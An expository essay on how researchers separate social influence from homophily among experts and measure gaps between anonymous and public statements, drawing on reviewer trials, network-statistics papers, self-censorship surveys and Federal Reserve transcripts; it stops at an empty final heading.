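Who is speaking may influence experts more than who speaks first. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned papers and reviewers at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence to discussions in which reviewers either could or could not see each other's names. Authors and reviewers were anonymous to each other throughout, so the trial did not test the effect of hiding authors' names.

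Rastogi and colleagues then identified the reviewer whose initial score had been closest to the final decision, meaning the highest scorer for an accepted paper and the lowest scorer for a rejected one. In each condition, they compared 242 papers that had both senior reviewers (such as professors) and junior reviewers (graduate students and postdoctoral researchers).

| Closest initial score | Names visible | Names hidden |
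|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewers only | 50% | 40% |
| Junior reviewers only | 25% | 29% |
| Both | 25% | 31% |

Seniority therefore worked as a status signal, adding influence beyond what senior reviewers wrote. The evidence is modest, with a p-value of 0.04 in a study that tested several questions. Nobody knows which decisions were correct, so senior reviewers may also have deserved some of the extra influence. This problem is common. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviewed 52 published experiments in working peer-review systems and notes that they do not measure a submission's true quality.

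Junior reviewers posted about 0.57 comments per paper whether names were visible or hidden, so the trial gave little support to the idea that visible names silence them. Senior reviewers posted more when names were hidden, 0.49 comments per paper compared with 0.40 when names were visible. Hiding names did not make the discussion measurably less polite. The senior conference members who oversaw the discussions could see every reviewer's name in both conditions, so the trial may have understated the influence of seniority.

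## Separating homophily from influence in social networks

In the peer-review trials, the organisers decided who would speak first or which reviewers would see each other's names. Outside such trials, experts usually choose their own co-authors, advisers and friends, and an investigator can only record who is connected to whom and what each person believes. Colleagues may agree more often than strangers because they chose people who already shared their views, so the difference in agreement is not a reliable measure of social influence.

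Colleagues usually agree with each other more than unconnected experts do, and *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* gives three possible reasons. They may have changed each other's minds (influence). They may have connected because they were already alike (homophily). Or they may share surroundings that affect them both, as when two toxicologists read the same test results in the same laboratory.

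### Agreement without influence

Suppose that nobody in a field influences anyone else's beliefs, and that half its members have a trait the investigator can't see, such as a taste for mathematical models. Of the people with the trait, 80% believe a certain claim, compared with 20% of those without it.

Two people who are alike in the trait agree if both believe the claim or both doubt it, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people who differ in the trait agree with a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If 90% of ties join people who are alike, the probability that a tied pair agrees is:

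0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.644

Only half of random pairs are alike, so random pairs agree with probability 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.5, compared with 64% for tied pairs. This means that 64% of people with a believing contact believe the claim, compared with 36% of people with a doubting contact.

None of this discredits the claim, since the hidden trait could be training in statistics as easily as a political leaning.

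Recording who changed their mind first doesn't solve the problem. Suppose everyone starts out doubting the claim, and each year 40% of the remaining doubters with the trait come to accept it on their own, compared with 5% of those without the trait. Among people who still doubt the claim after one year, 31% of those whose contact has already accepted it will accept it in the second year, compared with 16% of those whose contact has not. The rate is nearly twice as high even though the contact had no effect. A contact who accepted the claim early probably has the trait, so the other person probably has it too.

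### Why more data would not help

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that this problem is general. Their proof uses a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. For two researchers, Ian and Joey, the graph has these arrows:

- Each person's hidden trait affects what that person believes, both last year and this year.
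- Both hidden traits affect whether Ian and Joey are connected.
- Each person's belief last year affects the same person's belief this year.
- If the two are connected, Joey's belief last year may affect Ian's belief this year. This is the influence the investigator wants to measure.

But a second route also links Joey's earlier belief to Ian's later one:

Joey's belief ← Joey's trait → tie ← Ian's trait → Ian's belief

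Two arrows meet at the tie, which makes it a "collider". A collider normally blocks a route, but looking only at connected pairs opens it, and anyone comparing people with their contacts has to look at connected pairs. Joey's belief then helps to predict Ian's even if Joey has never influenced him. In the example above, if Joey has the trait, the chance that a randomly chosen Ian has it is still 50%, but among connected pairs it is 90%.

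Adjusting for Ian's earlier belief does not close the route, because his trait still affects his later belief directly. Adding a third person to the graph, letting ties change over time, or assuming that all relationships are linear doesn't close it either. Shalizi and McFowland (2016), in *Estimating Causal Peer Influence in Homophilous Social Networks by Inferring Latent Locations*, note that infinitely many mixtures of influence and homophily could produce any given pattern in the data. With a larger sample, researchers could therefore measure the pattern more precisely but still couldn't tell which mixture produced it.

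The investigator can close the second route by measuring either every part of the trait that affects the belief or every part that affects who forms ties with whom. However, both options require knowing what to measure.

### One-sided friendships

Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler thought they had found another way to separate influence from homophily in their 2007 study of obesity. People often name a friend who does not name them in return. If Ian names Joey but Joey does not name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey, whereas a shared cause should affect them equally. Christakis and Fowler found that the named friend's weight predicted the namer's weight better than the reverse.

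Shalizi and Thomas produced the same asymmetry in a simulation without any influence. Each of 400 people named one friend. People tended to know others who were like them in a hidden trait, but they preferred to name a friend near the middle of the trait's range. The trait's effect on behaviour also varied across that range. In about 77% of 5,000 simulations, the regression coefficient from the named friend to the namer was larger than the reverse coefficient.

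The preference for typical people makes the two sides of a one-sided friendship different. Shalizi's blog post *Return of "Homophily, Contagion, Confounding"* (2010) uses the example of people on a political scale, where someone who names a friend without being named back probably has more extreme views than the friend. One person's behaviour then predicts the other's better than the reverse. Something similar could happen if researchers with unusual methods cite mainstream figures who never cite them. A very large asymmetry might still be evidence of influence, but the investigator would first have to work out how much asymmetry homophily alone could produce.

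Copying can also lead to the reverse mistake by making a trait look like the cause of a belief. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas put people of two types in a network in which most ties joined people of the same type. Everyone chose an initial opinion by tossing a coin. Then, at each step, one random person copied a random contact's opinion. After a few hundred steps, most people of one type held one opinion and most of the other type held the opposite, although type had no direct effect on opinion. Similarly, if economists mostly doubt a claim and ecologists mostly accept it, the difference may come from copying within each group rather than from their training.

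In his reading list *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks*, last updated in April 2025, Shalizi writes that he is sure influence happens. But he also writes that most social-scientific studies of it "provide us with no information whatsoever", though he would call them suggestive if he were being more charitable. The available remedies all replace the missing information with an assumption, and some assumptions are easier to defend than others.

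### Following ties and beliefs over time

One remedy is to survey a whole group several times, recording everyone's ties and beliefs each time. Investigators then often fit a stochastic actor-oriented model, which Christian Steglich, Tom Snijders and Michael Pearson used to separate influence from homophily. In the model, people make small changes one at a time between surveys, such as adding a tie, dropping one, or moving their belief one step up or down a scale. The probability of each option is proportional to e^f, where f is the option's score, which depends on the person's situation.

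One coefficient in the score f represents a preference for contacts who already agree, and another represents a tendency to move towards the views of existing contacts. If moving towards their contacts' views raises a person's f by 0.7, they are about twice (e^0.7) as likely to move as to keep their current view. A computer simulates many possible histories and adjusts the coefficients until the simulated groups resemble the real one.

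Roughly, the model attributes agreement that comes before a tie to homophily and agreement that comes after it to influence. This works when people choose contacts for the belief itself, which the surveys record, but it can fail when they choose contacts for a trait the surveys don't record. Two researchers who share a taste for mathematical models might become co-authors in 2024 and separately accept a claim in 2026, and the model would wrongly count their agreement as influence. Shalizi and Thomas point out that the approach relies on strong assumptions about the mathematical form of people's choices and assumes that the recorded characteristics include every relevant one.

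In *Peer effect analysis with latent processes*, Starck (2025) studies decisions that people can't reverse. If one researcher signs an open letter before another, the second signature can't have caused the first. Starck models the sequence of decisions in continuous time and estimates the probable direction of influence even when nobody recorded the order. With enough data, the method can separate the effect of contacts' decisions from the effects of their characteristics and of shared circumstances, but Starck describes the data requirements as strong. The method suits signatures better than beliefs, because people can revise their beliefs.

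### Matching people who are alike

Another remedy is to compare people who are similar except that some have a contact who already holds the belief. In 2009, Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan did this for the spread of an online service among users of an instant-messaging network. They used 46 characteristics to estimate how likely each user was to have a contact who had adopted the service, then paired users with similar probabilities, only one of whom had such a contact. According to *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data*, they concluded that homophily could account for at least half of the adoptions.

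The other half is not necessarily influence, because matching removes only the effect of the characteristics the investigator recorded. Any homophily on unrecorded characteristics is still counted as influence.

In the hidden-trait example, suppose the investigator matches people on a fairly good questionnaire, one that identifies the trait correctly 80% of the time. Before matching, people with a believing contact were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the claim than people with a doubting contact. The true effect is zero, but the gap after matching is still 20 points, so matching has removed less than a third of the error.

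People's earlier choices may reveal more about them than their recorded characteristics. In *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, Easley, Patacchini and Rojas (2020) used machine learning to infer users' preferences from the items they had adopted before, then matched users on those preferences. Ignoring earlier choices led to a large overestimate of influence. Matching on inferred preferences reduced the estimate significantly more than matching directly on earlier choices and other observable characteristics. An investigator could match experts in the same way, using the positions they took in earlier disputes.

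### Inferring the hidden trait from the network

If people form ties because they share a hidden trait, the ties themselves contain information about it. Someone's contacts probably have the trait, and so do the contacts' contacts, so the network should fall into clusters of similar people. Shalizi and McFowland use this to estimate each person's position in the network, for example which cluster they belong to, and then fit the equation:

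Y(i, t+1) = a + b·Y(i, t) + β·(sum of contacts' Y at time t) + g·C(i) + error

Here Y(i, t) is person i's belief at time t, C(i) is their estimated position, and β is the strength of influence. If the estimated positions were exactly right, including them would remove the confounding from the hidden traits.

Shalizi and McFowland proved that the estimate of β becomes accurate as the network grows, provided that the network formed in one of two standard ways. In the first, everyone belongs to one of a fixed number of communities, and the probability of a tie depends only on the two people's communities. The chance of putting even one person in the wrong community shrinks exponentially with the number of people, and so does the error in the estimate. In the second, everyone has a position in a continuous space, and people who are closer together are more likely to form ties. The error still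 shrinks to zero, but the proof guarantees only a slower rate.

These guarantees hold only if the network formed in exactly one of these two ways and the investigator knows which, along with details such as the number of communities. Every lasting trait that affects the belief must be either fully part of a person's position or unrelated to it. The effects must also be linear or at least add together. A field in which people sort themselves both by discipline, which is a category, and by political leaning, which is a matter of degree, does not meet these conditions. In a network of any fixed size, the error can also be arbitrarily large if the hidden trait affects beliefs strongly enough.

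Um, Sweet and Adhikari (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Estimate Causal Peer Influence*, applied a more flexible version to teachers' beliefs about mathematics education. Teachers in one school district in the American Midwest had reported their beliefs in 2012 and 2013, and whom they went to for advice. Um and colleagues found no significant influence across the 11 schools they analysed, although some schools seemed to show it. In one, the number of teachers who strongly favoured letting students work things out for themselves rose from 17 to 23 of 26. In another, the number with low scores rose from 15 to 22. Um and colleagues suggest that a year may have been too short for influence to appear.

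In their simulations, the method also gave poor estimates when homophily was very strong, even if the investigator knew everyone's true position. People in each cluster had contacts with only a narrow range of views, so the data did not show how they would respond to other views. For the same reason, if two rival schools of economists never talk to each other, no statistical adjustment can show what would happen if they did.

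Recorded ties can also be a poor guide to who influences whom, since researchers read many people they have never worked with. *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing* (2026) therefore offers two models. In the first, influence travels along recorded ties. In the second, everyone influences everyone else, more strongly when their hidden positions are similar. The second model may be more realistic for a scientific literature, but it uses the same positions to represent both homophily and influence, so its estimates depend heavily on the model being right.

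### Asking how much homophily it would take

Instead of trying to remove hidden homophily, an investigator can ask how strong it would have to be to explain the result. Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, starts from a ratio. It is the share of people who hold a belief among those with a believing contact, divided by the share among those with a doubting contact. Clark then limits how much a hidden trait could have inflated this ratio, using the formula:

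B(a, b) = ab ÷ (a + b − 1)

Here a is how many times more likely the most receptive type of person is to hold the belief than the least receptive type, and b is the most that the frequency of any type differs between the group in question and connected people in general. The investigator calculates B once for people with believing contacts and once for people with doubting contacts, then divides the observed ratio by both values.

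In the earlier example, the observed ratio is 0.644 ÷ 0.356 = 1.81. People with the trait are four times as likely to believe the claim, so a is 4. People with the trait make up 74% of those with believing contacts, 26% of those with doubting contacts, and 50% of everyone. The two values of b are 0.74 ÷ 0.5 = 1.48 and 0.5 ÷ 0.26 = 1.92, which give B values of 1.32 and 1.56. Dividing 1.81 by both B values gives 0.88. Because this is below 1, homophily of that strength could explain the whole association, and in this example it does.

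Clark applied the method to the 2008 US bank bailout. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September and passed an amended version four days later, after 58 members switched from no to yes. Clark treated members as connected if they had recently worked on the same bills. After adjustment for party, members who had first voted no voted yes the second time in 27.3% of pairings with a colleague who had first voted yes, and in 23.7% of pairings with one who had first voted no.

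Party strongly affects both whom members work with and how they vote, so Clark used it as a yardstick for the strength of a hidden trait:

| Assumed strength of the hidden trait | Ratio after correction | 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.155 | 1.039 |
| A quarter as strong as party | 1.131 | 1.018 |
| Half as strong as party | 1.079 | 0.971 |
| As strong as party | 0.947 | 0.852 |

The evidence for influence holds if a hidden trait is a quarter as strong as party, but not if it is half as strong. Clark thinks a trait as strong as party is very unlikely once the analysis includes party, but considers half that strength reasonable, so the result is suggestive at best. Clark also took the benchmark for the trait's strength from the same votes, although the formal guarantee requires choosing it without looking at them.

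Earlier bounds had their own restrictions. Shalizi and McFowland note that Tyler VanderWeele's 2011 method assumes the hidden trait has only two values and does not interact with anything else. Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan avoided those assumptions but had to assume that the way people change their behaviour stays the same over time.

A more modest aim is to test whether there is any influence. Shalizi and Thomas suggest splitting the group into random halves and using the earlier beliefs of one half to predict the later beliefs of the other, ignoring the ties. Averaged over many such splits, the predictions should beat chance only if people influence one another. The test avoids the collider because it never selects connected pairs. But it may rarely detect real influence, since most people in one half have no contact with any given person in the other. Among experts it could also produce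 a false positive, because a new data set that everyone reads would shift beliefs in both halves.

Another check uses a contact who could not have had any influence. Felix Elwert and Christakis did this in 2008 when they studied how a wife's death affects her husband's health. They compared it with the effect of an ex-wife's death, since the man had also chosen her but no longer lived with her. To study experts, researchers might compare agreement between current co-authors with agreement between future co-authors who have not yet met. If future co-authors already agree as much as current ones, the agreement probably came before the collaboration.

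### Assigning contacts at random

Random assignment prevents hidden homophily because if a coin toss decides which researchers share an office, their traits don't affect who is connected to whom. In the example, the gap between tied and random pairs would disappear unless people influenced each other. A research institute could assign offices this way, and a conference could assign seats at discussion tables.

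The investigator has to record everyone's beliefs before the assignment, because office-mates will also share news and surroundings afterwards. Even then, the experiment can't separate the effect of a colleague's belief from the effect of their other traits. A colleague who believes the claim may also be more mathematical, better read or more talkative, and any of these could change an office-mate's mind. Randomising which scores a reviewer sees, as in the experiment with medical researchers, isolates the effect of the message better but leaves out the relationship between colleagues.

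Small expert communities also limit what such experiments can detect. An experiment would need about 385 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who hold a belief. And people may respond differently to colleagues they chose than to colleagues assigned to them, but in a real field the chosen colleagues are the ones that matter.

### Reviewers who know the authors

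Networks can also affect how experts judge evidence. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) examined reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid, not whether it is important. Reviewers could see the authors' names, and they recommended one of four outcomes, from rejection (1 point) to acceptance (4 points).

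Teplitskiy and colleagues built a co-authorship network of 1.8 million people and measured how far each reviewer was from the manuscript's nearest author. A reviewer who had written a paper with an author was one step away, and a co-author's co-author was two steps away. They grouped all greater distances together because their data on these were incomplete.

In the first round of review, reviewers of the same manuscript gave about 0.11 points more for each step closer they were to the authors. Closer reviewers tended to receive manuscripts that other reviewers also liked, so the difference was about twice as large when the comparison wasn't limited to reviewers of the same manuscript. In a model that adjusted for the manuscript and the reviewer's prominence, reviewers one step away recommended rejection 7.1% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the most distant.

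Reviewers might do favours for people they know, or they might belong to the same school of thought as the authors and share their views about which methods are sound. Teplitskiy and colleagues separated these explanations by looking at reviewers who had never worked with the authors. A co-author has something to gain from doing a favour, but a co-author's co-author has little more to gain than a stranger. Favouritism should therefore raise the scores given by direct co-authors and hardly affect anyone else's. If shared views are the cause, scores should fall steadily with distance in the co-authorship network.

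Scores fell steadily with co-authorship distance. Reviewers two steps away scored manuscripts 0.14 points lower than direct co-authors did, and the most distant reviewers scored them another 0.09 points lower. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. The journal accepted about 70% of submissions and had no limit on how many it could publish, so reviewers had less reason than usual to help friends or block rivals.

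Teplitskiy and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and some of their other results fit favouritism better. In a simpler comparison of reviewers of the same manuscript, direct co-authors scored it 0.42 points higher than the most distant reviewers, while reviewers two steps away scored it only 0.09 points higher. That looks more like a bonus for co-authors. Authors had also nominated more than half of the co-authors who reviewed their manuscripts, presumably choosing people they expected to be kind. Nobody measured the manuscripts' true quality, so close reviewers may have been too generous or distant ones too harsh. Distance and the reviewer's prominence together explained less than 1% of the variation in scores for the same manuscript.

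If schools of thought explain the pattern, excluding an author's friends from the review panel will not make it neutral. Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers from different parts of the network. They also note that an author with many co-authors is more likely to get a sympathetic reviewer by chance, even if reviewers ignore status.

We still can't tell from a shared school of thought how its members came to agree. A neuroscientist may have learned certain standards from co-authors, chosen co-authors who already held them, or come to hold them through similar experience. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a study of geologists' slow acceptance of continental drift. The measurements supporting the theory were widely known, but geologists' trust in them depended on which part of the world they had studied. Geologists who work in the same region are also likely to know one another,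 so their agreement could easily be mistaken for influence.

### What kind of influence

An experiment with random office assignments might show that having an office-mate who believes a claim raises a researcher's chance of accepting it by ten percentage points. That result wouldn't show whether the office-mate explained a good argument, the researcher trusted the office-mate's judgment without hearing one, or the researcher wanted to avoid a daily quarrel. Clark's analysis of the bailout has the same limitation. House members had four days to share information or put pressure on one another, and a colleague's vote would predict theirs either way.

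The way an idea spreads offers little help in telling evidence from conformity. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* presents a method for separating people who adopt an idea spontaneously, those who adopt it through a single contact, and those who adopt it only after enough of their contacts have. In simulated data, knowing when a person and their contacts adopted the idea was generally enough to tell these groups apart, though accuracy varied. But a researcher who waits until several colleagues accept a claim may be afraid to stand out, or may sensibly want several opinions before deciding. Similarly, a researcher who follows a single colleague may have been convinced by a proof, or may depend on that colleague for their next contract.

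## Gaps between anonymous and public statements

An investigator can test whether experts agree with their colleagues out of fear by comparing their anonymous answers with their signed ones. Signing a questionnaire doesn't change a toxicologist's evidence about a solvent, so if signing changes the answer, something besides the evidence is affecting it.

The economist Timur Kuran examined preference falsification, which is misstating one's view under social pressure, in the book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. People who keep quiet instead are censoring themselves, and colleagues may mistake their silence for agreement.

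In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a view but wrongly believe that most of the others accept it. Suppose ten toxicologists all privately doubt that a solvent is dangerous. The boldest will voice this doubt once one colleague has, the next once two have, and so on. Nobody starts, so each of them sees nine apparent believers. Then an eleventh toxicologist, who is about to retire, voices the same doubt, and the other ten follow one after another.

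To an outsider, this looks like the sudden collapse of an information cascade. An anonymous survey beforehand could have shown which it was. People in a cascade believe what they say, so their anonymous answers would match their public statements, but these ten would all have admitted their doubts.

### Asking with and without names

The most direct test is to ask everyone the same question, randomly assigning some to answer anonymously and the rest to answer under their own names. The gap is the share who express a view anonymously minus the share who express it by name. Without random assignment, the two sets of answers may come from different kinds of people. For example, an anonymous poll of a whole field could differ from its published statements just because senior members publish more.

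Suppose 40 of 100 anonymous respondents doubt a claim, compared with 25 of 100 named ones. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of:

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 100 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 100) = 0.128

The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28 points.

This design fails if respondents don't trust the promise of anonymity, and in a small field, job title and age may be enough to identify someone. Two other designs hide each person's answer even from the investigator.

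### List experiments

In a list experiment, half the respondents see a few harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a grant proposal this year", and report how many are true of them without saying which. The other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I doubt that this solvent causes cancer". If the two halves are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts estimates the share who hold the sensitive view. If the short list averages 2.3 and the long one 2.6, the difference is 0.3, so an estimated 30% hold it.

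The estimate is very imprecise because the harmless statements add noise. If each list goes to 100 people and the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(1² ÷ 100 + 1² ÷ 100) = 0.277

That is a margin of about 28 percentage points either way, so doubters could make up anywhere from 2% to 58% of the field.

Even if exactly 30% hold the view, an experiment of this size has only a 56% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The number of people needed per list for an 80% chance is:

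2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175

Cutting the margin to 10 points would take about 770 people per list, or more than 1,500 in all, which is more than many expert fields have. Surveying an entire field of 200 would hardly help, because each person still sees only one list. A list experiment like this one with the 59 people who answered the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders would have had a margin of about 51 points.

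An investigator can reduce the noise by choosing harmless statements that seldom apply to the same person, so that most people have similar counts. If the counts have a standard deviation of 0.6, the margin for 200 people falls to 17 points. Fewer people will also agree with every statement on the long list and so reveal their answer to the sensitive one.

### Randomised response

Randomised response uses chance to hide each answer. Each person privately rolls a die. Those who roll a one must say yes, those who roll a six must say no, and everyone else answers truthfully. Since two-thirds of people answer truthfully and one-sixth say yes because of the die, the share who hold the view is:

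(share saying yes − 1/6) ÷ (2/3)

If 36.7% say yes, the estimate is again 30%. The method is more precise than a list experiment but protects people less. In this example, 68% of those who say yes hold the view, so a suspicious employer could still learn something from an answer. People may also refuse to say yes when they roll a one. If half of them refused, the estimate would drop from 30% to 17.5%.

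| Method | What each person reveals | 95% margin with 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| Direct anonymous question | Their view | 6 points |
| Randomised response | A yes or no that may have come from the die | 10 points |
| List experiment | A count | 28 points |

The table assumes that 30% hold the view and covers only anonymous answers, so the investigator also needs a comparison group who answer under their own names. If the list experiment gives 30%, and 10 of another 100 people say under their own names that they hold the view, the gap is 20 points. The margin of error is still 28 points, so there may be no real gap.

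### Predicting colleagues' answers

To detect pluralistic ignorance, an investigator can ask people for their own view and for the share of colleagues they think hold it. If 40% doubt a claim but the average guess is 15%, doubt is more common than the doubters realise.

Respondents may misjudge how many colleagues privately doubt a claim because they know too few people outside their own school of thought, so a wrong guess doesn't prove that anyone is hiding anything. It helps to also ask them how many colleagues would express the doubt publicly. Respondents who expect 40% to doubt the claim privately and 10% to say so publicly think their colleagues are under pressure, though these respondents may be wrong.

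### A united front on radiation

Historians can sometimes measure the gap between experts' private and public statements by comparing a group's internal records with what it published. John Beatty, a historian and philosopher of biology, did this in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) for the panel of geneticists behind the 1956 US report on radiation. The panel had to decide on a maximum acceptable dose. Its members had separately estimated how many children in later generations radiation would harm, and their estimates varied enormously, but the report presented them as agreeing.

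According to Miller, Beatty found two reasons for this. The geneticists worried that if they seemed divided, physicists would claim to be the experts on radiation safety. They also believed that the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

Neither reason involves the geneticists' fear of one another. They disagreed openly among themselves and presented a united view only to outsiders, so a study comparing their private beliefs with what they said in meetings might have found no gap. A study therefore has to specify the audience, because people may say one thing in an anonymous survey, another to their colleagues and a third to the public.

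### What psychology professors keep to themselves

In interviews in early 2021, 41 scholars in psychology and related fields named research conclusions that they considered taboo. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024) reports an anonymous survey on ten of these conclusions, including that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution and that US social sciences discriminate against conservatives. The survey invitation went to 4,603 professors at 133 universities, and 470 answered at least some questions. The professors rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how confident they were that each conclusion was true or false and how reluctant they would be to share their belief in a professional setting.

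For each of the ten conclusions, some professors were completely certain it was true and others completely certain it was false. For nine of them, professors who leaned towards believing the conclusion were more reluctant to speak, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.50. The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, where those who doubted it were more reluctant (a correlation of −0.56).

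An evenly divided field can seem close to agreement when people on one side are more reluctant to speak. Suppose 50 of 100 professors believe a conclusion and 50 reject it, but only 20 of the believers speak up, compared with 40 of the others. Two-thirds of the speakers would then reject the conclusion.

Professors also rated the risks of sharing their views openly. On average, they put the risk of attacks on social media at 64 out of 100, ostracism by some peers at 55 and being fired at 18. Tenured professors, who are difficult to dismiss, were as worried and as reluctant to speak as those without tenure. Clark and colleagues suggest this may be because tenure does not protect professors from the consequences they fear most.

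Yet few professors wanted to punish anyone. The survey described a scholar who offers a genetic or evolutionary explanation for differences between the sexes or races in outcomes such as education or careers. Average support was 15 out of 100 for ostracising the scholar, 11 for shaming them on social media and 6 for firing them.

This contrast resembles pluralistic ignorance, but the professors never estimated how many of their colleagues supported such punishments. Their fears could also be realistic, because a few hostile colleagues may be enough to damage a career. If each of 40 colleagues independently has a 5% chance of being willing to organise a campaign, there is an 87% chance that at least one is willing.

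The survey had no comparison group answering by name, so it measured how much professors said they held back, not the gap between their anonymous and public statements. About 90% of those invited did not take part. Respondents resembled the invited professors in age, gender, academic position and politics, but the professors most afraid to speak may have ignored the invitation or answered cautiously. Clark and colleagues therefore suspect they may have underestimated belief in the taboo conclusions. They suggest handing out unmarked paper questionnaires at conferences and collecting them the next day in sealed envelopes.

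### Speaking and voting at the Federal Reserve

Investigators know more about what members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, said in private. Seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks discuss each decision, but only the governors and five of the presidents vote.

Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, used transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to record whether members agreed with the interest rate proposed by the chairman, Alan Greenspan. Voting members voiced disagreement 11.8% of the time but cast only 7.5% of their votes against the final decision. (Meade originally reported the first figure as 28% and later corrected it.) The votes also covered the "bias", the committee's stated leaning about its next move. Voters disagreed with Greenspan's proposed bias 19.1% of the time, so the full gap was probably larger than the one between 11.8% and 7.5%.

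Members without a vote disagreed about interest rates more often, 19.3% of the time. This may be because having a vote makes people more cautious, or because the non-voters were all regional presidents. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) found in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* that presidents disagree with the committee's decisions more than governors do.

Members can have good reasons to vote for a policy they argued against. Meade suggests they may have thought a disagreement too small to justify a formal dissent, or worried that frequent dissents would weaken the institution. They may also have wanted to support the chairman, who had to defend the decision before Congress. Meade cites a similar pattern among US Supreme Court justices in the late 1800s, who dissented in 40% of private conference votes but only 9% of official decisions.

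Tsang and Yang (2023), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained a machine-learning model to analyze decades of transcripts. The model compared each member's remarks with the chair's and learned which differences preceded a vote against the decision. Only 6.93% of votes between 1976 and 2018 were against, but the model found much more disagreement in what members said. This hidden dissent increased when inflation rose or unemployment fell, and members' personal characteristics, apart from education, explained little of it. Members therefore seem to have been responding to economic conditions. But the model can't distinguish a member who suppressed an objection when voting from one who raised it and then changed their mind.

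### When the transcripts became public

Staff had recorded the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the recordings were later erased. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay and later extended the policy to new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought the discussion was private with what they said once they expected the public to read it.

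Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to study the change in this way, and found that members became less likely to voice dissent. In a 2004 working paper, Meade and Stasavage had reported this for both interest rates and the bias. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, counted dissents by voting members in the 32 meetings before 1993 and the 32 after it:

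| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on the chairman's proposal | 325 | 320 |
| Voiced dissents | 48 | 27 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |
| Voiced dissent, then voted with the chairman | 27 | 16 |

Publicity reduced dissent in both speeches and votes, but the difference between the two totals hardly changed (13 before and 14 after). Members who voiced dissent were also about as likely to vote with the chairman as before (56% before and 59% after). Measuring only the gap between speeches and votes would therefore have missed the effect of publicity.

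Swank and colleagues propose that voiced dissent fell because the real debate moved out of the official meeting. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that governors had a "serious exchange of ideas" at a board meeting the day before, while members brought prepared speeches to the official one. The regional presidents did not attend these earlier discussions. Consistent with this explanation, governors' voiced dissents fell from 17 to 5, while those of the voting presidents fell only from 31 to 22. Easier decisions don't seem to explain the fall, since the committee changed interest rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one.

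Private meetings probably don't fully explain the effects of publicity. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) found that the effects they measured were stronger when they looked only at the presidents.

Hansen and colleagues also asked whether publicity made members prepare more. They compared the remarks of the 19 people who were members when the change came, using meetings up to four years before and after it. Members used 53% more numbers when discussing the economy and 45% more when discussing policy. In the policy discussion, they spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Prepared speeches had replaced some of the conversation. (The Federal Reserve also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short remarks.)

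Many other things changed in the 1990s, so Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans. Newer members have less established reputations, so they should respond more strongly to publicity. Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years' experience in the Federal Reserve, newer members increased their use of numbers more and brought a wider range of topics into the discussion of the economy.

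In the policy discussion, which began with Greenspan's own proposal, the newer members became more cautious. Relative to the veterans, they asked fewer questions and covered fewer topics than before, and their estimated probability of not dissenting rose by 3.5%. The average probability for all members did not change significantly. The estimates are based on the topics members discussed, which may be why they don't show the overall fall in dissent that other researchers found by reading the transcripts.

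Publicity seems to have made newer members both better prepared and more conformist. They also gained influence over the topics their colleagues, especially Greenspan, discussed. Hansen and colleagues conclude that preparation mattered at least as much as conformity, though influence over topics is only indirect evidence that newer members were better informed.

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate whether the committee's advice improved. They analysed 5,570 recommendations from 1970 to 2008 and counted a member as disagreeing if their preferred interest rate was at least a quarter of a percentage point from the chair's. After the change, disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points among governors and 4 among presidents.

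They then built a statistical model in which members care about choosing the right policy and about looking competent and unbiased. In this model, publicity made correct recommendations less likely in booms but more likely in recessions and overall. The main reason was that members suppressed their personal leanings towards higher or lower rates. Nobody can directly observe which recommendations were correct, so this result depends on the model's assumptions. But it shows how people can give better advice in public than in private, even when concern for their reputation causes the difference.

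### Other reasons for a gap

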